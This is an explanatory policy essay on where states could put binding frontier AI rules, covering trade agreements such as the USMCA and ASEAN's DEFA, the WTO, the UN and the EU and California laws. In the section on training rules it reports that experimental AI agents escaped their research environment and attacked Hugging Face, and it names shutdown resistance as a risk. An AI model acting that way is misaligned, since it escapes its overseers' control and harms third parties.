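# Choosing a forum for binding frontier AI rules: regional trade agreements or wider international bodies

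## The rules in question and the forums that could hold them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and people use them almost everywhere. The risks listed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) include help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

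If several governments agree that developers must assess and limit these risks, and want that duty in international law, they still have to choose a treaty to put it in. They could add a chapter to a trade agreement they already share, take the text to a worldwide organisation, or write a new treaty among themselves. Scholars use the term "forum selection" for choosing the institution in which states negotiate, adopt and enforce a rule. This choice largely determines which states have to consent and what a state loses by breaking the rule.

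Governments face this choice now. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that Brussels was pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The G7 and G20 are groups of large economies that mostly issue joint statements, so a binding text would still need another forum.

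### Training rules and deployment rules

A training rule applies while a developer is building a model, such as a duty to assess the dangers before starting any training run above a set size. A deployment rule applies when someone sells, releases or uses the model in a market, such as a duty to have outsiders test the model before offering it to customers in a given country. Release includes publishing a model's open weights, the parameters that let anyone run it without the developer's consent.

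Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. They argue that duties on training cannot straightforwardly replace duties on products, or the reverse. For example, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, agents running on experimental versions of the company's models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI was still testing those versions in its research environment, so a rule that starts at the point of sale would not have covered them.

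The difference also affects who can enforce each kind of rule. A country without a frontier developer can still close its market to a model, so it can enforce a deployment rule. But training takes place abroad, in companies that, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, such a country "cannot license or tax". To enforce a training rule, it needs the consent of the state where the developer works, which is a large part of the case for a treaty.

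Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, doubts that the consent will come. He argues that no international instrument can bind a US federal government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative, and that other states would do better to govern deployment. If he is right, a treaty's training rules would reach few of the developers that matter, whichever forum adopted them. The United States would then be a non-member, meaning a state that has not accepted the agreement. Activity in non-members can undercut a rule, meaning that it weakens the rule's effect or its members' willingness to keep it. For example, developers can move training to a non-member.

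### Two domestic laws as samples

The European Union and California already have frontier AI laws in force, and a treaty might borrow from either. Both laws identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, this measure works as a first filter because more training computation tends to go with more capability, and because regulators can detect and count computation, which depends on physical hardware from a concentrated supply chain. Some of the researchers they review object that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, which makes computation a rough proxy for danger.

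The EU's AI Act has a top tier called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51, in the European Commission's copy, presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" of this tier if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by its own decision. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development.

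So the Act covers training only for models that reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On that wording, a developer that never offers a model in Europe would not have to assess how it built the model. A treaty that copied the Act would have the same limit unless its drafters added a separate rule on training.

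The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but enforcement of the model rules began on time. In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more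 information about their recent safety incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall in the EU's top tier but outside California's law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires certain frontier developers to implement and disclose safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, currently within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for non-compliance.

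The law relies mainly on disclosure, and California has not yet made outside audits compulsory. Two further laws, signed in September 2026, regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes much stronger measures: state-set baseline standards, independent testing through training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lawmakers have drafted bills along these lines but have not passed them. On 1 December, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a plan to have state agencies begin preparing anyway, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track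 AI safety laws* (2026).

California cannot sign a treaty, since the US Constitution leaves that to the federal government. The federal government has so far focused on overriding state AI laws. As of late November 2026, it had pursued this only through executive action and proposals, not a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 can serve as a model text, but it does not indicate what the United States would accept.

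Treaty drafters would also have to set the computation threshold. Most of the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set it lower than either law does, at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, and some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build a model. Nearly everyone expects to revise the figure, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. One draft treaty has its parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and Heim and Koessler, two researchers on computation thresholds, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. States usually need years to amend a treaty, so a forum that requires fresh ratification for each change would leave the rule out of date almost at once. A forum that lets a committee of the parties adjust a technical annex would have a considerable advantage.

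### Binding, precise, enforceable

In international law, a binding rule is a treaty obligation that a state must carry out, even if the treaty sets no penalty for breaking it. The rule binds the state because the state consented to it. Only states and bodies such as the EU can join a treaty, so companies such as OpenAI cannot. A treaty on frontier AI would instead oblige each member to pass and apply a domestic law that binds developers. The rule could fail if a member did not pass or apply that law, or if a developer did not comply with it.

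Whether a rule is binding doesn't depend on how precise it is. Trade negotiators often use best-endeavour clauses, which commit a party to trying or cooperating but not to a fixed result. "The parties shall endeavour to cooperate on AI safety" would be a binding commitment, but a government could meet it by holding one seminar a year. Detailed rules can also be voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out in detail how companies can show that they comply with the AI Act, but they can choose whether to sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still meet the Act's own requirements.

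A third property is enforceability, which requires someone with the power to find a breach and impose consequences for it. A treaty can set a precise threshold and bind every party, yet leave an injured state able only to protest. Enforcement also depends on information. A November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

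Most existing rules fall short on at least one of these counts. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost all the bodies set up to evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings.

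The one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of 29 September 2026 falls short on all three. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord describes four layers of checks: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to verify them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. On paper, these overlap with what California now proposes to require.

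Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq it has no legal force, no supervising agency and no penalties. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish results. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment writes that a government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement because nobody could ever show a breach. The firm word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards.

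The Mondaq commentary does suggest that the accord could be useful as a template. A legal duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than a detailed specification of how to build a model, and the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to codify the steps. Treaty drafters face the same trade-off, because more specific rules become outdated sooner as the technology changes.

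### The candidate forums

A regional trade agreement is a treaty that gives its members better trade terms than others get. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers worldwide trade rules, uses the term even when the members are on different continents. Some newer ones are digital economy agreements, which deal wholly or partly with data, software and electronic commerce, and a few already mention AI. Some members of a larger organisation can also make a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join it.

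| Forum | Who may join | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Regional trade agreement | The negotiating states; later applicants on terms the members accept | Usually any member, for new rules and new members alike |
| WTO | States and self-governing customs territories that agree entry terms with the members | In practice any member, because decisions go by consensus |
| United Nations | In general, any state | No single state if the General Assembly votes on the text; any state if negotiators insist on consensus |
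| Council of Europe (46 European states) | Members, non-members that helped negotiate the treaty, and others by invitation | No single member when the text goes to a vote; usually any party, for an invitation to a further non-member |
| New agreement among a few states | Whoever the founders invite | Any founder; outsiders have no say |

The last column covers a state's power to stop others from going ahead with a treaty, not its ability to stay out, which any state can do by declining to ratify. By Schwab and colleagues' count, eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, five of them Latin American and none African.

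In a trade agreement, each member opens its market to the others' goods and services in exchange for access to theirs. Governments have also used this bargain to obtain commitments on subjects beyond tariffs, such as patents, labour standards and the environment. If a member breaks a commitment covered by the agreement's dispute procedure, a partner can take the case to a panel. If the partner wins and the breach continues, the partner can withdraw market access.

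Trade agreements appeal to people who want enforceable AI rules because members can withhold trade benefits from a partner that breaks its commitments. A stand-alone safety treaty seldom gives its members anything comparable to withhold. If one member promised to make its developers assess the risks of large training runs and then let them skip the work, a partner that won its case could raise tariffs on that member's cars. Carmakers with no stake in AI would then have a reason to press their government to enforce the assessments.

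The bargain suits rules on deployment better than rules on training. Deployment rules govern sales, often across borders, and trade lawyers have long experience with conditions on sales. If a developer skips a risk assessment before training, the breach happens inside the partner's territory and may not reduce anyone's exports, so it is hard to say how much market access the injured state has lost.

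## What trade agreements already say about AI

No known trade agreement obliges its parties to regulate how developers train or deploy frontier AI. A few have an AI clause, usually a request that governments cooperate, share information or promote responsible use. The firm obligations in trade agreements concern data and software, and they limit what a regulator can demand from a foreign developer. Negotiators wrote many of these obligations before frontier AI was a policy question.

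### From a passing mention to the ASEAN pact

In 2019, China and Mauritius signed one of the first trade agreements to mention AI. It took effect in 2021, and the mention has little to do with how anyone builds or uses an AI system. The first agreement with a separate article on AI was the Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020, according to Kushe and Mugdha (2025) in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, based on a United Nations database of trade agreements. In most later AI clauses, as in that article, the parties promise their best efforts to cooperate and exchange information. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 agreements that provide for AI to some extent and call the language "largely aspirational".

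The newest of these agreements is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of talks. It is the 11-member group's first stand-alone, legally binding digital economy agreement, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. It covers areas including data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

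"Legally binding" describes the treaty as a whole, but its AI provisions seem weaker. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* reports that after the signing Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, described AI as one of the areas in which the pact lets members cooperate. Nothing in Gan's account suggests that the pact obliges members to regulate how developers build or sell models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees the pact mainly as a chance to remove barriers to AI adoption in the region.

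Gan said the pact allows exceptions to its rules on data flows, because members have different concerns about privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Members that are ready can also start an initiative, such as freeing data flows in one sector, and the others can join later. This would let a few willing members adopt a frontier AI rule without waiting for the rest. But a member could also stay out of the rule and keep the pact's other benefits, and then its partners would have nothing to withhold from it.

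The pact enters into force 180 days after signing, according to Singapore's trade ministry, which makes the date 13 May 2027. It may not bind every member on that day. Before the signing, a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that each country would have to approve the text domestically and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification normally owes its partners little until it ratifies.

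### What "shall endeavour" commits a party to

The digital trade chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, does not mention AI. The chapter's text is published in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). Its closest provision to a safety duty for developers is Article 19.15, a best-endeavour clause on cybersecurity that requires little. Each party "shall endeavor to employ" risk-based methods to find and handle cyber threats, and to encourage companies on its territory to do the same.

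Suppose an American developer's experimental agents escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and attacked a Canadian company. If Canada complained under this clause, it would gain little by proving that the attack happened or that the developer had managed its risks badly, because the clause only requires the US government to try to encourage better practice. Canada would have to show that the government had made no genuine effort to do so. The United States could respond by citing a published guideline or a series of meetings on standards, and probably the White House accord of September 2026 as well. Even if Canada won, the United States could comply by starting to make an effort.

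Researchers disagree about how to classify "shall endeavour" provisions. TAPED, a widely used database of digital provisions in trade agreements, counts them as non-binding, on the ground that "endeavour" takes away the force of "shall". Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, score the phrase as a "strong commitment", worth four points out of five. Strictly, the party has a legal duty, but one that is very hard to breach. The share of AI provisions reported as binding therefore depends partly on which convention the researchers used.

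### What the counts measure

Estimates of how many trade agreements deal with AI differ enormously, mainly because researchers define an AI provision in different ways.

Few trade agreements contain AI clauses. Kushe and Mugdha report a WTO figure that, on the strictest definition, which requires an explicit reference to AI, 2% of regional trade agreements and digital economy agreements worldwide qualified in October 2025. Khorana and Mahate, also relying on the WTO, put the number of trade agreements in force at 375. Two per cent of 375 is seven or eight, well short of the 18 that Kushe and Mugdha count, so the 2% and the 18 must rest on different definitions or different sets of agreements.

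Khorana and Mahate study 16 agreements involving 50 countries. They look for rules in five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. In each area, they give an agreement up to five points each for how prominent the rule is in the structure of the text, where it appears (main text, annex or side agreement), and how strongly it commits the parties, for a maximum total of 75. The average score is 30, and the median is 40.

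The index measures how far trade agreements regulate the data that AI developers depend on, so an agreement could score all 75 points without mentioning model safety. The sample includes the USMCA, although its digital chapter never refers to AI. A high score may even mean that governments have given up some of their power to regulate. The strongest commitments in the sample protect data flows and bar governments from requiring local computing facilities. Provisions on open data and infrastructure are weaker and more scattered.

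*The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study by Sisto and van der Marel for the European think tank ECIPE, uses the widest definition. (A PTA, or preferential trade agreement, is another name for a regional trade agreement.) It starts from TAPED, which covers more than 430 agreements concluded between 2000 and 2022, and selects 22 types of provision that matter to AI, including bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions, data-protection rules and clauses on trade secrets. This yields 537 "AI-related" provisions in 137 agreements, and 60% of the provisions are binding. Nearly a third of the agreements in the database therefore count as dealing with AI under this definition, compared with one in fifty under the WTO's.

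Sisto and van der Marel then ask whether these provisions increase trade. They compare the number of provisions each pair of countries shares with exports in industries where many firms use AI. They control for anything that affects one country's trade as a whole in a given year, and for the existing level and trend of trade between each pair. Binding provisions are associated with about 13.2% more trade and non-binding ones with about 11.8% more. They conclude that soft cooperation can work nearly as well as hard rules.

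The evidence for this is thin, so it offers only weak encouragement to anyone who hopes to start with soft AI clauses. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. They hold up with data at four-year intervals, but lose significance when the model also allows for delayed or anticipated effects. The trade data end in 2020, before the China–Mauritius agreement took effect and just after Australia and Singapore agreed the first AI article. The estimates therefore mostly describe older digital rules.

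The result also may not carry over to safety. Exporters want compatible standards and easier data flows, so both governments may keep a soft promise because their own companies benefit. A duty to assess a model before training it costs the developer money and may delay a product, so the government has a reason to do the minimum, which a soft promise allows.

### Digital rules that already bind

Parts of the USMCA's digital chapter are much firmer. Several of its articles open with "No Party shall", and a regulator trying to control frontier models would have to work around at least three of them.

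Article 19.11 forbids a party to restrict the transfer of information across borders when a company covered by the chapter needs the transfer for its business. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense, so a rule against sending them abroad, perhaps meant to prevent theft, could fall under this ban. The article allows restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, as long as they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. Article 19.12 forbids a party to require local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, and it has no such exception. A government that required foreign models to run on servers its inspectors could reach would therefore have to justify the requirement under another provision of the agreement.

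The third is Article 19.16, which covers source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Governments began adding these clauses to trade agreements because companies reasonably feared having to hand over trade secrets to enter foreign markets. The question for AI safety is how much legitimate inspection the clause also prevents.

The ban in the first paragraph applies only when three conditions are met: a party requires the transfer of source code or access to it, the software belongs to a person of another party, and the party requiring this makes it a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of the software, or of a product containing it, in its territory.

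The ownership condition means the ban affects deployment rules more than training rules. The ban doesn't apply when a government regulates its own developers, because the software belongs to its own nationals. The United States could demand all of OpenAI's training code before a large training run without breaching Article 19.16. Canada could not demand that code as a condition of letting OpenAI sell a model in Canada, unless the exception applied. The clause could also affect a training rule if an American company trained a model in a Canadian data centre, because the company would be using its software there. But most frontier training takes place in the developer's home country, so the ban mainly restricts governments that import models, which depend on deployment rules.

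#### Do model weights count?

The ban also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". It doesn't define source code, and it doesn't mention model weights.

A developer could argue that weights are part of the algorithm. A computer produces an answer by carrying out a fixed series of arithmetic operations on the input, and the weights are the numbers in those operations. The steps give no useful result without the weights.

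The other reading seems stronger. The article protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it. Programmers write the code that defines the model's structure, but training sets the weights, which developers store in separate files. Someone who read all the source code would learn the model's structure but almost nothing about the values of its weights. On this reading, a regulator could demand the weights without demanding the code, even though the weights are usually the more valuable secret.

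Kushe and Mugdha say that current digital trade chapters do not address model weights. Weights may come up in the current USMCA review. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, kept by the trade association ICPA, lists an AI side letter on source code and model weights among possible changes, though this is speculation about the talks. A side letter could protect weights or deny them protection, and developers have an interest in having them protected.

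#### The exception for regulators

The second paragraph of Article 19.16 lets a regulatory body or court require a foreign company to preserve source code and make it available, but only for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" and with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, the code does not lose its trade secret status through such disclosure.

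If a Canadian regulator wants to inspect an American frontier model before its release in Canada, what it may do depends on how it approaches the inspection.

A trade agreement's source-code clause hardly matters if a regulator only wants to test a model's behaviour. Testers can put questions to a model, try to make it misbehave and record the results without seeing any source code. The regulator can also ask for a risk assessment or a safety framework. Most requirements in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are of this kind, so a treaty that copied them would be largely compatible with the clause.

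By contrast, a law requiring every developer above a computation threshold to deposit its source code before sale would make access a condition of sale, which the first paragraph forbids. To rely on the exception, Canada would have to show that a standing requirement for all large models is a "specific" inspection. It could argue that officials examine each model separately. The developer would reply that a demand made of everyone, for no reason particular to the model, is the general condition that the article is meant to prevent. The developer probably has the stronger argument, though the wording leaves room for doubt.

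Canada would have a stronger legal case if it opened an inquiry into one model because of a reported incident and asked for the relevant code. The words "inspection" and "examination" are not limited to products already on sale. Under its second paragraph, the article does not preclude such a request, even if the model's release had to wait for the result of the inquiry.

The exception also depends on who inspects the code, because it covers code that a company makes available "to the regulatory body". Several recent frameworks, including the White House accord, rely on independent private auditors. If Canada made a private auditor's access to source code a condition of sale, the requirement would be hard to fit within the exception unless the auditor acted for the regulator. Treaty drafters who want outside audits to cover source code should mention auditors explicitly.

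The chapter also does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the seller provides the code. This gives a large public buyer some influence, but not over models sold only to private users.

#### Critics and defenders

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, warns that the article could impede efforts to regulate AI in all three countries. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, attributes such rules to technology lobbyists who wanted to head off domestic regulation. By contrast, *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, presents the article as protection against forced disclosure of proprietary code and algorithms. For the same reason, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, lists it among the chapter's most important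 commitments in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026). The foundation also wants to narrow the procurement exclusion, which it thinks governments can use to get around the rules.

The two sides mostly address different problems. The defenders are thinking of governments that demand code to pass it to local competitors, and ITIF does not discuss the inspection of frontier models. The critics are right that the clause creates a legal risk for routine inspection of code before sale. But the clause has an exception, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives quotes, and a regulator with a particular reason to inspect a particular model has good grounds to use it. The larger danger may be that a cautious government drops a lawful rule to avoid a trade dispute over the word "specific".

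### Newer clauses with wider exceptions

Source-code clauses have changed since the first versions. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) compares several of them to advise ASEAN's negotiators. It distinguishes access to source code before a product reaches the market from access afterwards, when a regulator is investigating harm or a breach. The table combines the paper's findings with the text of the USMCA.

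| Agreement | Does the ban cover algorithms? | When may a regulator see source code? |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (Pacific Rim countries and the UK) | Not mentioned | No express right of access, though a government may require changes to the code to comply with its laws |
| USMCA | Yes, if expressed in the source code | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
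| UK–Singapore and Korea–Singapore | Yes, if expressed in the source code | For investigations, enforcement and legal proceedings |
| EU–Singapore | Not mentioned | Before and after market entry, including for conformity assessment |
| DEPA (founded by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore) | No binding source-code rule | The agreement sets no limit |

The CPTPP is the most awkward agreement for a regulator because it lets a government tell a company to change its code but gives the government no express right to see that code. The government would struggle to know what to change or whether the company had changed it. But the CPTPP's ban on demanding source code covers only mass-market software, and the USMCA's text has no such limit.

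The EU–Singapore agreement is the best model for a frontier AI rule because it expressly allows access to code for conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets legal requirements, often before anyone may sell it. A regulator would not need to argue that a routine check was "specific". A trade agreement can therefore protect trade secrets and still allow inspection before release.

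Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA follow this approach and allow access both before and after release. CNA reports that the signed pact covers source code. How broad its exception is will affect what an ASEAN regulator can later ask of a foreign developer. Some governments have preferred to leave source code out. The WTO's E-Commerce Agreement has no binding source-code rule, and the United States withdrew its own proposal for one during the talks. Mahusin and Prilliadi take the withdrawal as a sign that Washington was reconsidering how much regulatory freedom to give up.

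### The case for using trade agreements anyway

Kushe and Mugdha recognize that the existing clauses are weak but argue that trade agreements are still the best forum available. They consider a worldwide treaty improbable because the United States, the EU and China regulate AI on such different principles. At the WTO, a single member can block an agreement that others want, while the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 have produced non-binding principles. Two or a few governments can agree sooner and could test binding AI rules among themselves. A wider treaty could later build on the results.

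The proposals address several of the weaknesses described above. Every "shall endeavour" clause would come with a timetable for turning it into a firm commitment. A standing committee could update technical annexes, interpret the treaty and carry out joint audits. It could keep a computation threshold up to date without fresh ratification. The USMCA's digital chapter has no comparable body; its parties agreed only to "consider establishing a forum".

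Trade agreements already contain binding digital rules. Most of these rules restrict what governments may do, whereas a frontier AI treaty would have to require governments to regulate. There are precedents for that too. Article 19.8 of the USMCA requires each party to have a legal framework that protects personal information. Drafters could adapt this provision to require a framework that obliges developers to assess and limit the risks of frontier models.

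That precedent also has a weakness they would have to avoid. Article 19.8 sets few minimum requirements, and under a footnote, a party may comply through laws that enforce companies' voluntary privacy promises. If an AI chapter had the same footnote, a government could let its developers write their own safety promises and commit only to enforcing them. The chapter would be binding, but developers would still decide most of what it required.

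The proposals also leave out training rules. Kushe and Mugdha want governments to share audit logs and summaries of how high-risk systems behave, and to notify each other of safety incidents. Depending on its wording, the duty to notify might cover an accident during development, like OpenAI's in July 2026, but they propose no duty to assess a model before a large training run. They also want parties to ensure, as far as possible, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power, so that more countries can develop their own models. There may be good economic reasons for that, but it would increase the number of places where a developer could train a frontier model, which could make training rules harder to uphold.

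The hope that non-binding clauses will become binding has some precedent. Khorana and Mahate find that in agreements among English-speaking and Pacific countries, digital provisions first entered the main text and gained legal force later. But exporters pressed for free data flows because they had a commercial interest in them, and it is not clear who would press as hard for a safety duty. DEFA is a discouraging case. ASEAN's members negotiated it between 2023 and 2026, when international meetings already regularly discussed the risks of frontier AI, yet it still seems to treat AI as a field for cooperation.

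Membership is the hardest problem for Khorana and Mahate's case. The United States belongs to two of the 16 agreements they examined, the USMCA, which it declined in July 2026 to extend in its current form, and a digital trade agreement with Japan. China belongs to two others, its agreement with Mauritius and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a large Asia-Pacific agreement. Footnotes in RCEP let each government judge whether a restriction on data is necessary, which makes a breach very difficult to prove. None of the 16 agreements includes both the United States and China, so a training rule added to any one of them would not cover developers in at least one of the two countries.

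## The wider forums and what each can make binding

The WTO and the United Nations both include the United States and China, so a rule from either could in principle bind the governments of nearly all frontier developers. Whether either could adopt such a rule depends on its procedures, especially on which members can block it.

Many other bodies discuss AI but cannot make law on it. They host meetings and publish statements that the participants agree on. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still decide the outcomes of these processes, and that the outcomes are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. Such talks can still settle wording that later goes into a treaty elsewhere.

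| Forum | What would make an AI rule binding | Position on AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Consensus of the 166 members to add it to WTO law, and acceptance by each participant | No rule on frontier AI |
| UN General Assembly | A treaty text, then ratification by each state | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| UN Security Council | A binding decision with nine of fifteen votes and no veto | One high-level debate in September |
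| Council of Europe | Ratification of its AI convention | A treaty on AI and human rights, open for signature since 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear | A founding agreement with 29 signatories |
| Paris Call | Nothing; it is a declaration | Voluntary commitments by governments and companies |
| United States and China | An agreement between the two governments | Talks between the two presidents |

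### The WTO and its E-Commerce Agreement

The WTO can adopt rules for its whole membership, or it can add a plurilateral agreement, which becomes part of WTO law only for the members that accept it. The WTO's founding treaty lists these agreements in Annex 4, and adding one requires consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. A member that does not intend to join an agreement, and would owe nothing under it, can therefore keep it out of WTO law.

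Negotiations on the Agreement on Electronic Commerce began in 2019 and produced a text in 2024 on subjects such as electronic signatures and online consumer protection. Objecting members twice blocked its addition to WTO law, according to insider.gr's *ΠΟΕ*, a Greek account of a Reuters report. India, one of the main objectors, argued that trade agreements need the consent of the whole membership.

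On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members announced that they would bring the E‑Commerce Agreement into force among themselves anyway, under "interim arrangements", while they kept trying to get it into WTO law. The group covers about 70% of world trade, according to EIN Presswire's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force*. It did not include the United States, whose government was still reviewing the matter. A senior European diplomat told Reuters that the deal was a strong message to India and a few others that the rest would move on without them if they used consensus to block progress.

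The participants had left WTO law but still wanted to use the WTO's staff and offices. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the director-general, agreed to act as depositary, the official who keeps a treaty and receives states' ratifications. The plan also called for support from the WTO Secretariat, including in disputes. Other members challenged this on 14 and 15 July at the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the participants' plan to use common institutions without consulting the members those institutions belong to, but had no problem with the substance of the agreement. India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had, given the lack of consensus, and questioned the committee that the participants planned to set up.

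Brazil and the United States then objected too, although they normally support agreements among only some members. The US delegation insisted that the text was "not a WTO agreement". Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala argued that it was legal under international law to certify the agreement and that no WTO rule prevented it. But she also urged the participants, by then 67, to settle their position with the other members.

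The group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September, but these did not settle the matter. At the General Council of 5 and 6 October, the United States argued that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026), published two days later, found no real progress on any of the main subjects before the WTO. By then, India had put forward a paper on safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which may mean it is prepared to discuss terms. WTO members planned to take up the paper in November.

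#### An AI agreement by the same route

Suppose sixty governments wrote an agreement that required risk assessments before large training runs, and asked the WTO to add it to Annex 4. Pakistan's position in July suggests this would be hard, because a government can accept the whole text of an agreement and still object to how a smaller group brought it in. Softening the text might therefore not win consensus. The sponsors would also need the United States not to object, and it has disputed the e-commerce group's methods and, as described below, opposed a global regulator for AI.

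If the request failed, the sixty could still apply the agreement among themselves, since the veto at the WTO only keeps an agreement out of WTO law. But they would lose much of what attracts people to a trade forum, because a WTO member normally needs the organisation's authorisation to raise tariffs on a partner as a penalty, and it can get that only for breaches of WTO agreements. A tariff imposed as a penalty for breaking an outside AI treaty would probably itself breach WTO rules unless an exception covered it.

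Slow negotiation is another difficulty. The e-commerce group took about seven years from the start of negotiations to reach interim arrangements, even though exporters wanted rules.

### The United Nations

The UN has 193 member states. Its General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but on subjects like AI these are recommendations. The Assembly can also vote to adopt the text of a treaty, which then binds the states that ratify it.

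The Security Council has a stronger power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter: it can make decisions that bind every member state, including those that had no vote. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. A resolution requiring all states to regulate frontier developers could take the same form. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it, so the Council cannot impose a rule on the United States or China, where most frontier developers work, without that country's consent.

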